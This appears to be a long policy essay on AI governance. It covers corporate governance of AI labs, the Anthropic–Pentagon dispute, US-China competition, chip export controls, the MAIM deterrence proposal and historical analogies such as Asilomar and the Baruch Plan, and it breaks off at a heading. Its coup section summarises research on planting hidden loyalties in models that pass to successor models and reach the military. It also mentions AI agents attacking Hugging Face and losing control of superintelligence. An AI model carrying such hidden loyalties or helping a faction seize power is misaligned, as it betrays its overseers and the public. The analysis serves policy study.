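A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it hardly forces them to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered in Delaware, where only shareholders, and not members of the public harmed by a model, can sue over this duty. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2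 million worth.

OpenAI's foundation owned about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, so its power comes from its right to appoint directors rather than from its shareholding. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also gets its power from appointing directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that it let shareholders override the trust because the arrangement was experimental. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it makes the trust weakest when nearly all the investors oppose it, which is when an independent body would be most useful.

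### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board tried to use its full formal power. The nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors, including Microsoft, had no seats on it. On 17 November four of the six directors exercised their legal right to dismiss Altman, its chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk. The board could have kept the company's name and its legal control of the models, but not the people who knew how to build the next one.

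Altman's return to OpenAI does not prove that boards are powerless. The directors gave the public almost no details about why they had removed him, so employees had little reason to take their side. The directors also won an outside investigation, and Altman lost his board seat until it ended. The investigators found in March 2024 that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

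A board that wanted to stop a dangerous project would face the same difficulty, because it would need the support of key staff and of whoever supplies the computing power. In 2023 the staff used their influence to restore a chief executive. In principle, staff could also use it to make a chief executive slow down, so a letter with 1,134 signatures deserves some attention even though it has no legal force.

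### When the company and the government disagree

In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

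Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The companies face a trust dilemma. If all of them refuse, the government must accept their limits or do without their technology. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order, although Altman said the agreement respected similar limits.

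Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the department had made under a different law. Both rulings were interim, and neither decided whether a supplier can permanently limit how the military uses its AI. Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost a customer, and the military found another supplier. A single company's refusal therefore did little to limit what the state could do, and Anthropic needed a court to protect it from some of the punishment.

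That result counts against a strong version of the "technopolar" thesis. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argue that technology companies have become something like sovereign powers, because they set the rules in the digital spaces they run and understand AI far better than any government does. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that governments cannot regulate AI alone and should include the companies in the negotiations.

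The US government's dealings with the laboratories in the summer of 2026 fit the thesis better. In June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. An earlier version had allowed 90 days for the voluntary review, and the final one allowed 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In August the leading companies accepted a framework for these reviews that the administration did not plan to publish (Fortune, 2026), so the public could not check what either side had promised. Still, the companies' influence over the terms depended on the government's choice to ask for cooperation instead of seeking a law. Officials could reverse that choice, and they had shown in February that they could press a company hard.

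### The case for letting leaders decide

Laboratory leaders see dangerous behaviour in training before outsiders do, and they can judge which research a slower pace would help. They can also act faster than governments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison is harsh but has some basis. METR's team was working inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei promised the arrangement, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

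Amodei also claims that good practice spreads, which he calls a "race to the top". When new employees chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Altman's promise to match the evaluators is at least consistent with this claim, although he had other reasons to agree in the weeks after his company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

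Critics object first that nobody elected the laboratory leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but questions whether the industry should police itself. Amodei argues that companies should set standards while legislatures work on laws, and he has asked for those laws. This is a reasonable answer if the laws are passed. If they aren't, the companies' temporary standards will become permanent, and people outside the United States will have no influence over them.

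The laboratory leaders also have money at stake. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company slowed equally, the leading company would probably stay ahead. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. A financial motive does not make a warning false, and lawmakers can address this motive by exempting small companies, as California did.

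A subtler objection is that laboratory leaders help shape the public beliefs that justify their own decisions. If the public believes that AI is coming anyway and that authoritarian states will build it first, a careful American company has to take part. Amodei makes this argument often. Quartz read an earlier essay of his, from January 2026, as partly a "positioning statement" for his company. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so Anthropic partly causes the race he describes as a fact. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that this is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's best practices still fall well short of what is needed. The counterargument is that Chinese companies are building powerful models and would not stop if Anthropic did. The disagreement depends on how much slower everyone else would go without Anthropic, and nobody has a good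 estimate of that.

### Using AI to seize power

A more extreme danger is that a few people could use AI to take control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has always required many helpers, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. A coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, refusals would matter much less.

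They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a laboratory could train a hidden loyalty into a model. If that model helped to build later ones, the loyalty might pass to them and eventually reach the armed forces. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computer networks. A president is well placed to attempt the first, and a laboratory chief the second and third.

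This is still speculative. No AI system in 2026 could replace an army or a civil service, and several laboratories have models of similar ability. The danger would grow if one laboratory automated its research and moved far ahead. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, that companies adopt firm rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, and that several parties share access to the most powerful systems. Embedded evaluators could do some of the inspections. Broader ownership might also help, but only if it included voting rights.

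The objection applies to governments too. Moving control from a chief executive to a president could simply change who can misuse it. Anthropic, for example, limited what a government can do with AI by refusing to allow mass surveillance, though few people would want such limits to depend on one company's terms of service.

### Asilomar, where scientists did hold back

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. By Berg's later account, scientists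 everywhere complied.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with safety conditions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments.

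The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its federal research money. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was much safer than people had feared.

Conditions made this restraint unusually easy. Most of the scientists worked at universities and depended on a few public funders, so those who wanted to stop could reach nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed. Waiting delayed their work by months but lost them no customers, and they knew from the start that a conference would review the pause. Scientists also had to publish to get credit, which would have exposed anyone who ignored the pause.

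The pressure grew once the research promised commercial rewards. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA. Public funding gave the NIH power over these researchers, but private companies could choose whether to follow its guidelines.

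The organisers of Asilomar also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely aside, and most of the people who might have suffered from an accident had no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed them. The panel let the work go ahead with extra precautions.

Berg himself doubted that others could easily repeat the success. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists of the 1970s had mostly worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many later researchers worked for companies. The leading AI laboratories are an extreme case of that change. They keep their most important results secret, their researchers can make a lot of money by being first, and no public funder can cut off the laboratories' budgets.

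## The US-China race, chip export controls and deterrence

Leaders of AI laboratories often cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down, and American officials cite it as a reason not to regulate. The argument combines four claims: AGI would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, China is trying to be first, a lead would give the United States time to make AGI safe, and the United States can keep its lead. Since 2022 the US government has tried to protect that lead by restricting exports of AI chips. Some strategists think that neither country could win such a race, because each would sabotage the other's AGI project before it was finished.

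### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research and turn AGI into superintelligence within about a year. A country with superintelligence would then dominate countries without it, an advantage he compared to that of nuclear weapons. He feared that dictatorship might become permanent if China built superintelligence first. He wanted the United States and its allies to stay well ahead, spend part of their lead on safety and then negotiate a worldwide safety agreement from a position of strength.

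In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that most American policymakers at the time had a more modest goal: a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true, a race would be extremely dangerous for everyone in it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival. Anyone who rejects them has little reason to race.

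### Would AGI be decisive?

According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved so suddenly that rivals could neither catch up nor interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a government cannot safely invade a country that can still destroy several of the invader's cities.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers can position their weapons so that some would survive any attack. An attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right at once and could never rehearse the whole operation. Greater intelligence would not supply missing information. For example, no outside computer can predict which of two plans a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. Even a brilliant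 weapon design would depend on thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Defenders can also take countermeasures, many of which do not require AGI. Fearon worries more that AGI will help terrorists and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction or spread distrust.

Fearon's argument is convincing about a single strike that disarms a nuclear power, but less so about slower forms of dominance. A country whose economy grew several times faster than its rivals' could gain a great deal of influence without invading anyone, and nuclear weapons do little to prevent that. Fearon doubts that this prospect would justify an arms race either.

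Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They suggest that asking whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be too confident in Fearon's limits, but, as Fearon points out, it does little to justify racing, because nobody could trust even their own government with unlimited powers.

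### Is China racing?

A 2017 Chinese government plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But more recent policy concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

A race to superintelligence would probably look different from the current competition between the US and China. Rendall and colleagues find none of the secrecy and tight technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and spread almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of them probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when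 the government treats their work as a matter of national survival.

About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale shipments to the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Tehran Times' *Jensen Huang’s exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained*. If Beijing expected AGI soon and thought it would be decisive, it would probably have let them in. However, it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and that policy could strengthen China in a longer race.

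There is some evidence on the other side. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's goal, and the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has long said that he wants to build AGI. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military, but Paul Triolo, a China specialist, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no military links. A company's ambition does not establish what its government intends, but companies are doing most of the racing in the United States, and a Chinese race could begin in the same way.

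Public evidence cannot rule out a secret project, but Katzke and Futerman think one would be very hard to hide because it would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers. The evidence for a Chinese sprint to superintelligence is therefore weak, though China could start one if its leaders believed that the United States had. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead, but by then it was building many more missiles.

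### Would a lead make AGI safer, and could it last?

The claim that a lead makes AI development safer has some theoretical support. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that is further ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take those precautions. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced a policy of global AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

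A long lead might also provoke an attack. China might think a limited war preferable to permanent American dominance, and Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk:

- China does not know what superintelligence could do, in which case it is not racing and the United States has no need to.
- The American project stays secret, which is unlikely for something so large.
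- China thinks it might win, which requires a race so close that the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

They also cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader. That is weak evidence, because players risk nothing by starting a war. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a real government would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

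For superintelligence to be decisive, it would have to improve faster than any rival could respond, which would leave its developers very little time to find out whether their methods of controlling it still worked. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to seize power at home.

The American lead might not last in any case. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could obtain their key AGI discoveries within 12 to 24 months. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union. Better security would help, but it could slow research and put off talented people. Katzke and Futerman add that it might concentrate the work in one place, where a single attack could stop it. They argue that China will keep up if it can steal the research and will have more reason to attack if it cannot.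 But if China could neither steal the research nor attack, it might negotiate instead.

Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which competition tends to reduce, as it did when Anthropic redacted METR's report.

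### Two models of the same race

Many people who favour racing accept that it is dangerous but think cooperation is impossible. Whether cooperation is possible depends largely on what each government would do if it were sure the other was holding back. Two standard games lead to opposite answers. In the table, a higher number means a government likes the outcome better.

| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
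|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in the top two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government most prefers to race alone, while in the trust dilemma it most prefers that both sides hold back, because it thinks even winning the race would probably end in war or loss of control of AI.

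Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected values are as follows:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Racing is worth 4*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Racing is always better by 1, however trustworthy the rival.
- In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one half.

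At least with these payoffs, a government in a trust dilemma therefore has reason to hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, even if it isn't certain.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND take the more pessimistic view in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it fully trusted its rival, so inspections alone would not help. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever broke it.

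Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma and that restraint requires little trust. They give joint restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, a race between both sides 1 and holding back alone 0. (These values follow their text. Their table swaps the values for racing alone and holding back alone.) On these numbers, holding back is better whenever *p*, the probability that the other side also holds back, is above one in nine, or about 11%.

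This threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to hold back alone. If superintelligence is decisive, a government that holds back while its rival races could lose its independence, which is surely much worse than an arms race. Lowering the value of holding back alone from 0 to −20 raises the threshold from 11% to about 72%. The assumption that superintelligence is decisive therefore makes misplaced trust very dangerous, as well as the race itself. Cooperation remains possible, but each side would need much better evidence about the other than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

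In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, it would do better to wait. Inspections would only have to make Chinese cheating less likely than an accident at home, not prove that China was complying.

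The payoffs in both games depend on what leaders believe. A president who thinks AI is easy to control will probably prefer to race while the other country holds back, but one who expects disaster will not. The two governments may also be playing different games. If one would race whatever the other did, and the other knew it, both would race. Restraint therefore requires each government to fear the race and to know that the other does too.

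Governments can provide some of this knowledge without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share methods of keeping AI under control, since nobody benefits when a rival loses control of its system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing makes everyone a little safer and suggests that the country providing the information is not simply trying to win.

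### Chip controls since 2022

The US government has mostly tried to slow China down. Its main tool is the export licence. Companies must get one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, before they sell advanced chips to certain buyers. The controls also cover chips that factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make with American technology, so they apply to almost every leading AI chip.

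BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers it uses, in bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP but more memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a TPP of about 2,400.

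| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales to China of the best AI chips and of tools for making them | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | New limits that covered the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking tools | China banned exports to the United States of several metals used in electronics |
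| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for AI chips worldwide | The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | In August the administration agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Permission in principle to sell the H200, with 25% for the US government | Beijing held up large-scale imports |
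| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Existing providers had 90 days to get a licence |

The decisions on the H20 and H200 are hard to explain as parts of one strategy. In April 2025 the US government treated the H20 as too dangerous to sell freely to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. Eight months later Trump offered China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and fund American research. Critics reply that China will use the chips to catch up. Rendall and colleagues take the reversals as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either.

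### Smuggling and remote access

Smuggling is one of the two main ways Chinese companies have got around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the only direct evidence comes from court cases, online sellers and journalists.

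The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how difficult enforcement is. Within three years, it grew from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming firm into one of Asia's biggest buyers of American chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia’s China loophole*. US officials are investigating whether some of its chips ended up in China, and Megaspeed denies the allegations. Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025, which was still open in November 2026. According to Tehran Times, The New York Times reported that a Commerce Department inquiry had stalled after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted an official, although the department has not publicly accepted that account.

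Chinese companies could also get access legally by renting restricted chips in data centres outside China, including in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

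BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reversed that position. The agency filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides each application individually. The rule exempts commercial systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

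"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or in several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Training DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing performance as H100s. A company using 750 such chips could in principle repeat that training in about five months. The threshold therefore blocks the largest training runs but still allows useful work, and a customer might get more computing power by using several unconnected data centres.

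The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Before November, licences were already required for about 40 countries, and for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American companies operating in the five new countries are exempt if their suppliers report the sales. A Malaysian company can therefore face a delay that an American competitor in Malaysia does not, under a rule that Malaysia had no part in making. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

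Responsibility within the US government is unusually unclear. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between departments. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The bill did not become law, so a data centre company could plausibly challenge the rule in court.

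The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced controls on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This leaves an odd gap in a policy meant to protect an American lead, since weights are much easier to move than chips.

### Did the controls work?

Supporters of the controls can point out that China has received only about a tenth of the computing power shipped since 2022, whereas before the controls it accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. These figures measure different things, but they suggest a substantial loss. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to make American policy look effective, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

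Critics of the controls can point to the quality of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In The Cairo Review, Triolo cites DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls cannot stop Chinese companies from building advanced models. He also blames the controls for hundreds of billions of dollars in costs to the chip industry, for Chinese retaliation over rare earths and other minerals, and for blocking international work on AI safety. But he asserts the cost figure without measuring it, and the two governments continued to hold talks on AI despite the controls.

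DeepSeek V3 is weaker evidence against export controls than it appears. DeepSeek trained it on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. V3 therefore shows that the first version of the controls had a serious flaw, but not that tighter controls would fail. Critics have a better argument, which is that the controls changed incentives. Scarcity encouraged Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Both effects will grow with time, while the controls hurt China most at the beginning.

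The two readings are compatible. A company with fewer chips can still train one excellent model, especially if it learns from work that others have published, but it will find it harder to run many experiments at once or to serve hundreds of millions of users. If AI starts to do most AI research, the number of chips will also limit how many AI systems a country can run as researchers, and the controls may then matter more than they have so far. Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without the controls, and official figures understate how many chips those companies can use because some are smuggled or rented.

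Even on a generous estimate, the United States leads China by months. Aschenbrenner's plan requires it to use some of that time for safety, but the export controls do nothing to ensure this.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject a Manhattan-style project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), because China would notice it and respond. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect the rivalry to produce what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It works in five steps:

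1. A country considers an AI project that could let it dominate the others.
2. Its rivals watch for such projects with their intelligence services.
3. They expect to suffer whether the project succeeds or fails, because they would be at the mercy of a country that succeeded and in danger from a system that nobody controlled.
4. They threaten to sabotage the project, and do so if it continues.
5. The country foresees this and does not begin.

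*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this already roughly describes the position of the United States and China. It proposes making their position more stable by having governments agree on a ladder of responses, build data centres far from cities and make their AI projects easier for others to inspect.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because sabotage must succeed before a rival has a decisive superintelligence. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can still retaliate, so it can deter an attack without being able to prevent it. If a country would notice 80% of its rival's projects and could stop 70% of those it noticed, it would stop 56% of all projects, and 44% would succeed. A leader who expected to dominate the world might accept those odds.

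**Visibility.** The paper argues that a serious project would be hard to hide, because it would need large data centres and many employees, and governments already spy on one another's technology. But outsiders can see a data centre without knowing what its computers are doing, and the decisive advance might be a better algorithm that needs no new buildings. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists hiding and hardening AI facilities among the ways to prevent attacks on them. A country that took these precautions would be safer from sabotage, but it would also weaken the deterrent and might look as if it were preparing to race. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile defences, and agreed in 1972 to limit them.

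**Thresholds.** A threat only deters if the other side knows what will trigger it. One proposal is to watch for AI systems that improve themselves with little or no human involvement. But companies reach this stage gradually, and it is not obvious what share of research must be automated before China should act. Brundage distinguishes between threatening to enforce an agreed standard and attacking because no standard exists. An agreed standard would make the threat clearer and its use easier to justify, but the two governments would have to negotiate it first.

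Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to start with limited measures and escalate only if those fail. Placing data centres in remote areas would reduce deaths if the conflict became violent. But the target might not know who had attacked it or whether more attacks were coming. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation are much less effective when an attacker can stay hidden. The target could also blame the wrong country or mistake a technical failure for sabotage. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to correct such a mistake.

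**Recoverability.** Sabotage that destroys a project's equipment does not destroy what its researchers know. They could rebuild, perhaps in secret and with more public support than before. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) rejects the idea of deterrence by sabotage. One reply to the point about rebuilding is that a rival able to disrupt a project once can threaten to do so again, so the country gains nothing by rebuilding. That may hold for a project that depends on a few enormous data centres, but it will become less true if better algorithms allow smaller ones to do the same work.

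## Nuclear weapons: the failed Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over putting nuclear technology under international control before they came to rely on deterrence, but the talks failed in 1946. In 1968 they agreed on a more modest treaty to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. They later limited their own arsenals too, but those limits have since lapsed. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, probably in part because of the treaty.

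### An international owner for nuclear technology

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of the committee's report. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished in March, argued that inspections alone would not work. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions.

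The report therefore proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work itself. Any government caught running a plant for that work would be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, treated so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no country would have a monopoly if the arrangement collapsed.

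Denaturing turned out to be a false hope, as other scientists warned soon after the report came out. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the report also did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, and it deliberately avoided enforcement.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan in several ways:

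- Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto it.
- The first step would be a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would guarantee to eliminate its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).
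- Private companies would mine and refine uranium under the authority's supervision.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Baruch presented his plan, which put inspections before disarmament, on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons, destroy all existing ones within three months and work out inspections afterwards. Each country would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

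The order of the steps mattered because either side could stop partway. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, warned that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose its research and uranium before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan put nearly all the risk on the United States. Neither man offered a first step in which both countries gave up something of similar value. Such a step would have been hard to devise when only the United States had the weapon.

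Soviet leaders had other reasons for refusing. Inspectors would learn where the Soviet nuclear facilities were, and several American generals favoured attacking the sites. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The vote at the end of December would not have reassured Moscow, since ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission supported Baruch, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still could not pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

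Baruch's campaign against the veto was probably a mistake, because it made the plan harder to accept and added little to it. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could threaten war regardless of the voting rules.

Stalin might have rejected any version of the plan. After Hiroshima, he committed himself fully to building a bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb.

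### Timing, secrecy and sincerity

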